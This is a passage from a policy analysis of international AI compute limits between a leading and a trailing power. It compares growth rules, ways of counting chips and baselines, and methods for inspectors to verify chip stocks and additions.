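Here a and b are constants. If both countries use the same methods and put the same share of their stock into their largest training run, the difference in quality between their best models is

b × log10(leader's stock / trailing power's stock)

How far ahead a country is depends only on the ratio of the two stocks. A country with 500 units is as far ahead of one with 100 as a country with 100 is of one with 20, even though the first gap is five times as large.

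Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, or half to one generation of models, where a generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Applied to the ratios in year five, this gives:

| Ratio | Tenfold steps | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (equal percentages) | 0.70 | 8 to 17 months |
| 2.2 (different percentages) | 0.35 | 4 to 8 months |
| 2.0 (equal additions, limited production) | 0.30 | 4 to 7 months |
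| 1.2 (equal additions, full use) | 0.08 | 1 to 2 months |

This rule of thumb gives a lead of 10 to 20 months at the current ratio of about 7. That agrees with ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese AI would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models. The actual gap is about half that, so even a constant ratio doesn't guarantee the leader a constant lead in models. The same ratio would also give a longer lead under a treaty that slowed growth.

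CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues against comparing national totals, because China needs only enough concentrated compute for one of its developers to match the best American one. If five American companies divide the leader's 100 units equally, each has 20, which equals the trailing power's total. But the trailing power could match one of them only by giving a single developer everything, leaving nothing for its other companies or for users. CSIS expects this approach to fail in the long run, since a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030. China's largest projects are still well short of that. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would have the computing speed of about 80,000 H100s, less than the world's largest site had in September 2024.

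The absolute gap matters more for how many AI systems a country can run at once. If each system needs c units of compute, a country with S units can run at most S/c of them. The leader can therefore run

(L − T) / c

more systems than the trailing power, where L and T are their stocks. If one unit runs 10,000 AI agents, the leader can run 800,000 more than the trailing power under equal additions. After five years of equal percentages, it can run about 6 million more. These could be researchers, programmers, customer-service agents or military analysts, so the difference could matter a great deal even if both countries had equally good models.

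The compute that each system needs is also falling. Worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing speed grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, because newer hardware has better memory and connections. Each unit of compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Equal additions would hold the gap at 80 units of compute, but if this trend continued for five years, those units could run about 17 times as many agents as they can today.

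The ratio still matters here, because an extra million agents is a smaller advantage over a rival with ten million than over a rival with none. For some purposes, though, a country's own stock matters more than the ratio. Chan says that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, science and government services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. A country with that aim needs enough chips for its factories and hospitals, however many its rival has. If Beijing later came to believe that AI could rapidly improve itself, the ratio would matter much more to it.

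The lag is the easiest measure to explain to politicians, but it can mislead because it lengthens whenever growth slows. The one-year lag that remains under equal additions also counts the same as a one-year lag today, even though a year's additions will by then be a much smaller share of either country's compute.

### Which rule each side would choose

A leader that wants to preserve its advantage in models would choose equal percentages. Some American proposals on chip exports already resemble such a rule. AI Frontiers proposes selling China enough chips to keep American compute at around eight or nine times the Chinese total. It argues that more compute supports more domestic research and more customers for American AI, and gives Washington more influence over how others develop and use the technology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop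 chip sales whenever the ratio falls below 10. His version would be harsh as a treaty rule, because the trailing power in the example could add nothing until the leader's stock had doubled to 200 units.

Some American governments would reject even a favourable fixed ratio. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the aim in advanced chips was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". A government with that aim would want limits only on its rival.

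The trailing power has good reason to prefer an equal ceiling or equal additions, but the choice between them depends on its aims. The ceiling gives it parity, while equal additions leave it behind but with 811 units after ten years instead of 456, if it can build them. A government worried about American superiority should choose the ceiling, but one that mainly wants chips for its own economy may prefer equal additions because they let it keep growing. If it chooses equal additions, it should bargain hard for the right to save unused allowances, which would add 82 units by year five if its production doubles annually.

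These preferences can reverse. A leader that expects its rival's factories to make little progress may do better with equal additions for a while. With the trailing power's production at 10 units and doubling, equal additions of 79 units produce a ratio of 6.0 after one year and 5.2 after two, compared with a constant 5 under equal percentages. The leader also has at least as much compute as under the 50% limit for the first three years. If it believes those years will decide the competition, it should prefer equal additions, even though that rule seems egalitarian.

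The trailing power's preferred rule could change over a longer period. If it can build as much as it likes and cares mainly about its own stock, it does better with flat additions for the first eight years. From the ninth year, 50% annual growth allows it more compute, with 769 units against 732 that year and 1,153 against 811 the next. Under the growth rule, it would still have only a fifth of the leader's compute.

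The most important reversal would come if the trailing power expected to build faster than the leader. Suppose the leader can't add more than 79 units a year, perhaps because it runs short of electricity, while the trailing power's production keeps doubling. Without an agreement, the trailing power overtakes the leader in the sixth year and ends that year with 650 units to the leader's 575. Under equal additions, it would always stay behind. The trailing power would then have reason to reject equal additions, which had looked generous when it could build little, and the leader would have reason to offer them. An equal ceiling would also protect the leader from being overtaken, but the leader would have to give up its lead.

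China doesn't seem close to that position. Astral Codex Ten expects it to solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s, and 聯合新聞網 reports that some analysts think it will need at least ten years to match today's most advanced chipmaking machines. But a treaty signed now could still be in force then. If the Chinese government believes its chipmakers will meet their 2030 targets, it may already see equal additions as a limit on its future strength. The US government has more reason to offer equal additions while China still needs American restraint if it also believes those targets will be met.

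## Choosing the unit and the starting figure

Every comparison so far gives the leader 100 units and the trailing power 20, which assumes that both governments agree on what a unit is and how many each has. Even honest governments could disagree about both, and the choice of unit alone can change the ratio by as much as a year of equal additions would.

### Putting unlike chips on one scale

The simplest unit is FLOP/s, but a chip's speed depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits usually lets a chip do about twice as many operations a second. An H100, for example, does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and about 1,978 trillion 8-bit ones. A treaty that sets limits in FLOP/s therefore has to specify the format.

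Total processing performance, the measure behind the Diffusion Framework's quotas, largely avoids the problem:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) doubles it because each step contains two operations. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 1,978 trillion at 8 bits, and multiplying either speed by its bit length gives a TPP of 15,824. American chip controls have relied on TPP since the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a Commerce Department rule that simplified the earlier criteria.

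Compute is easier to picture as a number of equivalent reference chips, but the conversion depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* uses 8-bit speed, whereas Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed or TPP in their draft treaty. An older chip that runs no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers counts for twice as much under the 16-bit conversion as under the 8-bit one.

None of these measures includes memory, which matters a lot when comparing the H100 with Huawei's Ascend 950. *DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950*, a post on a software developers' website, lists the Ascend at 1 petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) with 8-bit numbers and 2 with 4-bit numbers. It lists the chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory, as 4 terabytes a second. The H100's bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes a second. The H100 also has no 4-bit mode, so it runs 4-bit models at its 8-bit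 speed.

| Measure | H100 | Ascend 950 | One Ascend in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, petaFLOP/s | 1.98 | 1 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 8,000 | 0.51 |
| Speed on 4-bit models, petaFLOP/s | 1.98 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 4 | 1.19 |

A million Ascends therefore equal 510,000 H100s by 8-bit speed and 1.2 million by bandwidth. Speed is the better guide to training, but bandwidth often matters more when a model generates text, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory. If the trailing power owned only Ascend 950s and the leader only H100s, switching from 8-bit speed to bandwidth would raise the trailing power's 20 units to about 47 and cut the ratio from 5 to 2.1.

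The unit also changes the trend. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte rises from nearly 3 times to 9. Nvidia's lead in compute would therefore only roughly halve. By Epoch AI's measures, worldwide compute grew 2.6-fold last year in speed and 4.6-fold in capacity to run AI agents. A 200% growth limit, which allows compute to triple, would fall between the two.

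A treaty could limit both speed and memory. Scher and colleagues consider speed more important, but they add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to their limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives 512 gigabytes for four Ascend 950PR cards, or 128 each. A cluster of these cards would pass the memory limit at 11 cards but the speed limit only at 32.

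These ratings also overstate what chips do in practice. Training usually achieves 20 to 60% of a chip's rated speed, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. A treaty should probably still count rated speed, because counting achieved speed would require access to every workload and would let a country hold more chips by using them inefficiently.

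Any unit will eventually go out of date. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the American government's older measure of computer performance because that measure couldn't keep up with new designs. The old formula gave systems built from cheap, widely available processors ratings similar to those of specialised machines of greater military importance. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that chip speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth about fivefold. When the parties change the unit, they should also convert the old baselines, or the change will look like growth.

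Electrical power would be a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about twice Koopmanschap and Barten's general estimate. An equal cap in megawatts could therefore give China about half as much compute as the United States. The cap would also allow more compute as chips became more efficient. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, but its compute grew about fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

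### Whose compute it is

A data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve customers in a third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts machines by location, but cautions that location doesn't determine who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* likewise separates the compute AI developers use from the compute they own.

Suppose the leader has 100 units on its own territory and rents 8 of them to the trailing power's companies. Its own companies also have and use 15 units in third countries. The trailing power has 20 units at home, and its companies have 4 abroad.

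| Count by | Leader | Trailing power | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 80 |
| Owner | 115 | 24 | 4.8 | 91 |
| User | 107 | 32 | 3.3 | 75 |

If the treaty counted compute by location, a country could escape its limit by building abroad, and if it counted by owner, a country could rent compute instead of owning it. Counting by user closes both loopholes, but customers change constantly and cloud companies may not know who is behind an account.

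American export rules have counted chips both by destination and by recipient. For countries with a quota, exporters had to add up the TPP of every chip and report a separate total for each destination, according to the rule text on CustomsMobile. The exemption for small shipments, in BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, applied to each recipient. A buyer headquartered in a listed country that bought chips for another company to operate could count them against that company's allowance.

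A workable treaty rule would assign each chip to the country where it is located if that country is a party, and otherwise to its owner's home country. The parties would then report rentals between them and move the rented units from the owner's account to the user's. In the example, this gives the same totals as counting by user, 107 and 32, without anyone tracking every customer worldwide.

But rented compute is less secure than owned compute because the owner's government can cut it off, as Washington tried to do in November 2026 with its rule on overseas data centres. If the trailing power lost its 8 rented units after the baseline date, its limit should stay the same so that it could replace them. Beijing would probably insist on this.

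### Idle, old and consumer chips

Idle chips should count towards a limit on national capacity because their owners can switch them on at any time. Scher and colleagues propose counting broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. This avoids arguments about whether a chip is obsolete.

Old chips make up little of the current stock. Developers have trained frontier models on each generation of chips for about four years, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. If a stock triples every year, chips more than four years old make up at most 1/81 of it, or about 1%. After four years of 50% annual growth, they could make up 1/1.5^4, or about 20%. A treaty that excluded them would therefore cover almost the whole stock at first but could later miss about a fifth of it.

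*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of regulation. Epoch AI excludes gaming chips from its sales estimates, although some AI practitioners use them. Its *Machine learning hardware* is broader and lists any graphics chip that has trained a notable model or that a major cloud company rents out for AI work. A treaty could ignore gaming chips in people's homes but count them in clusters above Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold.

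Sastry and colleagues also argue that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. This is true of a single chip with a specification sheet, but much less true of a country with rented, idle and ageing chips of many kinds.

### What to add up for a training run

A limit on training runs needs its own rules for what computation to count, because developers train a model in several stages and often use other models along the way. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities. The most detailed guidance on counting is in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission. It recommends counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, and any computation that creates training material specific to the model's current state.

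Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, clearly counts. So does reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Training after pre-training used to take so little compute that it could be ignored, but it took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1.

Generating data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play because its value depended on the program's skill at the time. They would exclude the compute a model uses to write text that developers can reuse to train other models, although the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation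 among the activities that count. Under a treaty with a strict limit, this exclusion would be a serious loophole, because a developer could shift work from training to data generation.

Models built on earlier models raise similar problems. In distillation, a new model learns from an existing model's answers. Erben and colleagues would count the compute that produced the answers, but not the compute that trained the existing model. Under a treaty, this would favour the leader, which has the largest older models to learn from. If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, 10^25, instead of the total, 10^26. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way. Counting only the largest may be acceptable for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, but a treaty that bans larger runs should use the total.

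The study also leaves out abandoned experiments. A limit on national capacity covers these automatically, because the chips count whatever they are running.

Developers can estimate a run's total from its hardware or from the model itself:

training compute = chips × rated speed × time × share of rated speed achieved

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that the model trains on. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In 23 comparisons, the two methods' results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest averaging them, but a treaty could also use the higher result. Scher and colleagues do this for number formats, counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is greater, so that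 a developer can't halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

### Which baseline each rule rewards

Even an honest government can choose the defensible counting method that suits it best, and the best choice depends on the treaty. For example, the trailing power might be able to justify a baseline of either 20 or 25 units.

| Rule | Limit after 5 years from 20 | Limit after 5 years from 25 | Extra allowance |
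|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 50% a year | 152 | 190 | 38 |
| 40 units a year | 220 | 225 | 5 |
| Equal ceiling of 456 | 456 | 456 | 0 |

If a limit lets compute grow by a fraction g each year, d extra units in the baseline raise the limit by d(1 + g)^t after t years. A government would therefore want to count its idle, retired and rented chips, and to use the unit in which its hardware scores highest. A freeze at the baseline creates the same incentive, but the benefit stays at d units.

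Building up before signing works even better, because the extra chips are real. The three million H200s that McGuire considers, about 27 units, would raise the trailing power's baseline from 20 to 47 and its five-year limit from 152 to 357. The leader could buy even more. If both countries doubled their stocks during the talks, the leader would still have five times as much compute, but the treaty would start from a combined 240 units instead of 120. Negotiating a freeze could therefore lead countries to add compute faster before they sign it.

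An equal ceiling gives countries a reason to undercount their chips instead. The limit doesn't depend on the baseline, but a country can keep any uncounted chips on top of it. Under a ceiling of 456 units, a trailing power that holds 20 and declares 15 could later declare 456 and hold 461. The government that claimed its rented chips under a percentage limit would now want them counted as the leader's. If the ceiling is below the leader's present stock, the leader also gains from undercounting, because it doesn't have to scrap uncounted chips.

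An absolute growth limit depends least on the baseline. If inspectors check only each year's additions, they don't need a baseline. If they compare the total stock with the starting stock plus the permitted additions, overstating the starting stock by five units raises the limit by five units, and that error doesn't grow. After five years, it is about 2% of the trailing power's limit, compared with 25% under the percentage limit.

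### Past, present and averaged base years

A past base date, like the one in the 0.2 target, removes the reward for building up during the talks. But it also changes the ratio between countries' stocks if those stocks have been growing at different rates, for example if the leader's tripled in the year before signature while the trailing power's grew by 92%.

| Baseline | Leader | Trailing power | Ratio |
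|---|---|---|---|
| One year before signature | 33 | 10 | 3.2 |
| At signature | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Average of the two | 67 | 15 | 4.4 |

The earlier date favours the trailing power, but both countries would start above their limits. With 50% growth allowed from that date, the trailing power would have to wait about seven months after signature before it could add anything, and the leader about 20 months. The parties would also depend on old records, since inspectors can't tell from a visit what a data centre contained a year earlier.

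Inspectors can check a present baseline against real buildings, but the count takes time. Scher and colleagues give countries 120 days after their agreement takes effect to register their chips. In that time, the United States would add about 39% to its stock at growth of 170% a year, and China would add 24% at its recent pace of 92% a year. A growth treaty should therefore base its limits on what each country had on the day of signature, even if the count finishes months later. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' largest warships, listed the ships to scrap by name. Listing individual data centres would similarly make it harder to add new ones to the baseline.

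An average of several years is a compromise. If the baseline is the average of three year-end counts, a last-minute purchase of 27 units raises it by only nine. Averaging also smooths out irregular deliveries, such as China's jump in the last quarter of 2025. But in a fast-growing industry, the average is well below the present stock. Negotiators could use the average to set the ratio between the two baselines, and the present stock to set their total. With a ratio of 4.4 and a total of 120 units, the baselines would be 98 and 22.

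### What a 10% error does to measured growth

Even with an agreed unit and date, the parties would have to rely partly on estimates. Suppose a country's stock grows from 100 units to 150, and independent estimates of the two stocks are each uncertain by 10%. The relative uncertainty of the growth factor is

√(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14

The growth factor is 1.5, so its uncertainty is 1.5 × 0.14 ≈ 0.21, or 21 percentage points. Growth of 50% could easily appear as anywhere from 29% to 71%. To reduce the uncertainty to five points, each estimate would have to be accurate to about 2.4%. Measuring 50% annual growth over five years would reduce the uncertainty in the average yearly rate to about four points, but a violation could go unnoticed for years.

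A consistent undercount does much less harm when the limit is on percentage growth. If the same method misses a tenth of the chips at both dates, the estimates are 90 and 135 units instead of 100 and 150, and the measured growth is still 50%. Under an absolute growth limit, the same undercount would make additions of 50 units look like 45, and under a ceiling it would hide 15 of the country's 150 units.

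The errors cancel only if the method misses the same share both times, which is unlikely when the mix of chips changes. Epoch AI's sales model estimated that Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding the versions made for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures of 4 million and 6 million, but he counted each Blackwell chip as two because it contains two pieces of silicon, so his Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million chips. If his figures are right, the model was about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. With the same errors, a country that had 100 units of compute in Hopper chips and added 50 units in Blackwell chips would appear to have increased its compute by 39% instead of 50%.

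## Verifying a stock and verifying its growth

Outside analysts make mistakes about Hopper and Blackwell chips even though no one is trying to deceive them. A government that meant to cheat would hide the chips its rival was least able to find. How much it could hide depends on where inspectors look, and they can check at several points between the chip factory and the finished model.

### From the factory to the buyer

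Very few plants can make the processors for advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Most come from versions of a single manufacturing process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. Inspectors at these plants could count the silicon wafers going in and the processors coming out, so they would know how many chips might exist before any were sold.

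This would need permission more than new technology. The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, is a precedent. Inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, and they weighed, and sometimes X-rayed, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors can learn much less about a crate of chips from the outside, so they would have to enter the chip plants.

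The main gap in verification is the number of working processors, because factories discard many defective ones, especially in China. If a plant gets 42 good processors from every hundred but reports 40, it has 5% more than it reports. Inspectors therefore need to watch testing as well as production. Someone could also tamper with the chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects well enough against this. Tampering doesn't affect a count of chips, but it matters if a treaty relies on chips to report their own location or activity.

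A packaging plant then joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM at scale, and that TSMC dominates advanced packaging. Inspectors can count the memory and compare the result with the first count. If a country receives enough HBM for a million chips but declares 900,000, it has to explain the difference.

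HBM records alone wouldn't be enough for China. About half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 use slower memory, so a treaty that tracked only HBM would miss them. Chipmakers can also stockpile memory before inspectors arrive, as Huawei did before the American controls.

Sales records show who bought the finished chips, and outsiders can already learn a lot from them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could learn more by requiring manufacturers and distributors to hand over their records. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the Commerce Department track where American chips are sold.

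Records are weakest when a buyer resells chips or hides its real owner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends stricter background checks on customers to find concealed owners. Smugglers have often got past the existing checks. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

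### From installation to the workload

When a chip reaches a data centre, inspectors can match its serial number to the sales record and put a camera in the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could start doing this immediately. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also require a new register every 90 days and two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip.

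Chips could eventually report their own locations. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. IAPS considers the method cheap and almost immediate, but it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It also depends on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine reply in the chip's place. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand covert attacks by a capable state.

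Electricity use and cooling equipment can reveal undeclared sites. How well this works depends mainly on the size of the site, based on figures from Koopmanschap and Barten and from Scher and colleagues. The training times assume that the chips run at 8-bit precision and half their rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | Days to train with 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' deadline for finding it |
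|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Transmission lines, very large cooling plant | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 12 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a container | 117 | Day 100 |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Chinese sites may be somewhat easier to find, because Huawei's data centre at Horinger uses about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as the table assumes. At that rate, a site would reach 10 megawatts with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents.

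A large electrical load doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts, and aluminium smelters also use power around the clock. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state disguising its sites could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

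Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites, already does similar work with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But inspectors can't count chips at sites they don't know about or can't enter. Scher and colleagues would let military and intelligence sites rely more on automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors, which they acknowledge might seem unfair.

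Finding out what the chips are doing is the least developed part of verification. One method is to make the data centre record every job, rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust, and show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. The accounting has to be nearly complete. A site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a month, and by Scher and colleagues' figures a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700. If the operator accounts for 95% of the time, the remaining 15,000 chip-days are enough for a forbidden run.

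*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a cluster. Auditors could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and check it. Another approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips, because training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does. Both approaches become harder if a developer spreads a training run over many small sites.

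These methods were still at the pilot stage in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which reruns work from one rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes tests by the startup Lucid Computing on racks of H100 servers, in which a government-funded team tries to fool the verification. Success on a rack would be useful evidence, but it might not carry over to the largest sites, which have hundreds of thousands of chips.

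### What each rule requires inspectors to prove

The rules need different combinations of these methods.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | The total stock, including hidden chips | Registers, inspections and searches for undeclared sites |
| Absolute growth limit | Each year's additions, and retirements under a net limit | Production and delivery records |
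| Percentage growth limit | The starting stock and each year's additions | Both of the above |
| Limit on training runs | What the chips are doing | Workload checks at every site large enough to matter |

A fixed ceiling requires inspectors to show that no other chips exist, which is much harder than counting the chips in front of them. They may have some time to do this, because a ceiling can be set above current stocks, whereas a freeze would take effect immediately. Under an equal ceiling of 456 units, a leader that starts with 100 and doubles its stock every year takes 2.2 years to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues allow two years to find the smallest clusters their treaty covers.

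A percentage growth limit also depends on the starting stock, but a larger baseline raises every later allowance, so a state would usually do better to declare its chips than to hide them. A state that wanted secret chips for a military project might still hide them and accept the smaller allowance. But a state is more likely to cheat by declaring chips that don't exist or don't work, which inspectors can catch by asking to see them. A percentage limit therefore needs more kinds of evidence than a ceiling, though counting the stock may be easier.

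The allowance under an absolute growth limit doesn't depend on the starting stock, which makes the limit look simpler to verify. But if the limit is net, inspectors also have to check retirements. If the leader has 300 units, retires a fifth of them in a year and installs 100 new ones, 60 of the new units are replacements and 40 are growth. Inspectors then have to confirm that the 60 old units are really gone. At that point, faked retirements could matter more than secret deliveries.

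A limit on training runs depends more than any other limit on the verification methods that are least ready. Knowing how many chips a country has does little to enforce it. A country with 1.6 million H100-equivalents can complete dozens of runs of 10^24 FLOP every day, so cutting the number of chips by a tenth would hardly restrict it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that even checking the total FLOP used to train a model would not be enough.

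### Whether growth is easier to verify

Growth is probably easier to verify than stock. New chips pass through a handful of factories, whereas existing ones could be in any of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that use more than 0.1 megawatts, or in buildings that nobody has labelled as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

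Hidden stocks also wear out. If a fifth of the chips fail each year, 5 hidden units shrink to 1.6 in five years unless the state can replace them secretly. Records of new chips also gradually come to cover most of the stock. If the trailing power adds 40 units a year, only 20 of its 220 units date from before the treaty after five years, even if it retires nothing. Strict control of production would therefore make mistakes in the first count matter less.

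But controlling production does not at first address chips hidden before the baseline. Suppose the trailing power has 25 units and declares 20. If it then adds exactly 40 units a year, every delivery record will be correct, but it will still have 5 units more than it admits. Those 5 units equal a quarter of its declared stock at the start. The share shrinks as the stock grows, but this helps the leader little if a secret project needs those chips immediately.

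Production at undeclared plants is a smaller danger for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to keep secret, and they expect this to remain true for several years. An undeclared shift at a declared factory is more plausible. If SemiAnalysis is right about the capacity of SMIC, China's leading foundry, diverting 1% of it could yield at least 100,000 Ascend processors a year. Those processors would still need memory, so inspectors should compare the supply of processors with the supply of memory.

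Small yearly excesses are harder to rule out. Suppose a state may add 40 units a year and secretly adds another 5% of that allowance. After t years it has hidden

0.05 × 40 × t = 2t units

After ten years this is 20 units, which equals the trailing power's initial total but is only 4% of the 500 units the leader could legally have by then. However, a secret project could use all 20 units for one purpose, while most of the declared chips would be serving customers under inspection. If 100 units equal America's stock, 20 units are 2.2 million H100s. Running for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, they could train a model with 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 15 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

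Retirements reduce the total. If a fifth of the hidden chips fail each year, the state has about 9 hidden units after ten years instead of 20. Under a percentage limit, the hidden amount grows much faster because the yearly additions do. A leader that starts with 100 units, grows at 50% a year and conceals an extra 5% of each year's permitted additions would hide

0.05 × 100 × (1.5^10 − 1) ≈ 283 units

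after ten years. That is about 5% of its own legal stock but a quarter of everything the trailing power could legally have.

Inspectors also benefit from measuring over more years. If they measure each year's additions with a random error of 10%, or 4 units, the error in a ten-year total is about 4 × √10 ≈ 13 units. An excess of 20 units in that total would be suspicious but not conclusive. If inspectors could halve the yearly error, an excess growing at the same rate would be twice the accumulated error after four years. More years don't help if the method always misses the same kind of chip, and a cheating state would look for a kind it misses.

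The state would also need 220 sites to hide 2.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters of 10,000. If each site independently had only a 1% chance of being discovered, the probability that inspectors found none would be 0.99^220, or about 11%. Smaller sites are harder to spot from above, but using them would require more buildings, more technicians and more people who know the secret and can keep it.

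A state also has little reason to cheat on a growth limit until the limit constrains it. Huawei's 2026 output equals about 8 units on this scale, so under an allowance of 40, China could declare every chip and still have most of the allowance left. In the early years, inspectors would therefore mainly need to watch the leader, whose additions are easier to see.

### How visible each country's additions are

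Most American chips pass through foreign suppliers before they reach an American data centre. TSMC makes and packages them in Taiwan, two of the three main memory makers are South Korean, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Nvidia and the large cloud companies also publish quarterly accounts. To hide a large purchase, an American government would need several companies, and probably other governments, to keep it secret.

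Estimates based on these sources still contain errors, as Epoch AI's estimates of Hopper and Blackwell shipments do. Company accounts also don't show where each chip went. The companies could send chips to third countries, or to government projects they don't disclose.

China's additions to its AI compute increasingly come from domestic chip plants, whose records foreigners can't check. Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by at least a factor of two. Beijing's quarterly totals can't be used to resolve such disagreements, because a change in counting rules can look like an increase in chips.

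Uncertainty about China's chip output currently matters less than uncertainty about a leader's. Missing half of Huawei's 2026 output would leave 4 units uncounted, while a 15% undercount of the 40 units a leader adds, like Epoch AI's undercount of Blackwell chips, would miss 6. If China's factories grow as planned, the gap in China's count will become the larger one, so Washington has reason to secure access to those factories before their output becomes large.

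Equal inspection rights would therefore benefit Washington more than Beijing. Washington would learn a great deal from entering SMIC's plants, while Beijing could learn much of what it needs from suppliers outside the United States. Beijing might object that inspections would expose the chipmaking methods it is trying to develop under American export controls. It might also distrust records from Taiwan and South Korea, which depend on American protection. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that these suppliers and their governments have their own interests and would want something in return for cooperating.

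### How long preparation would take

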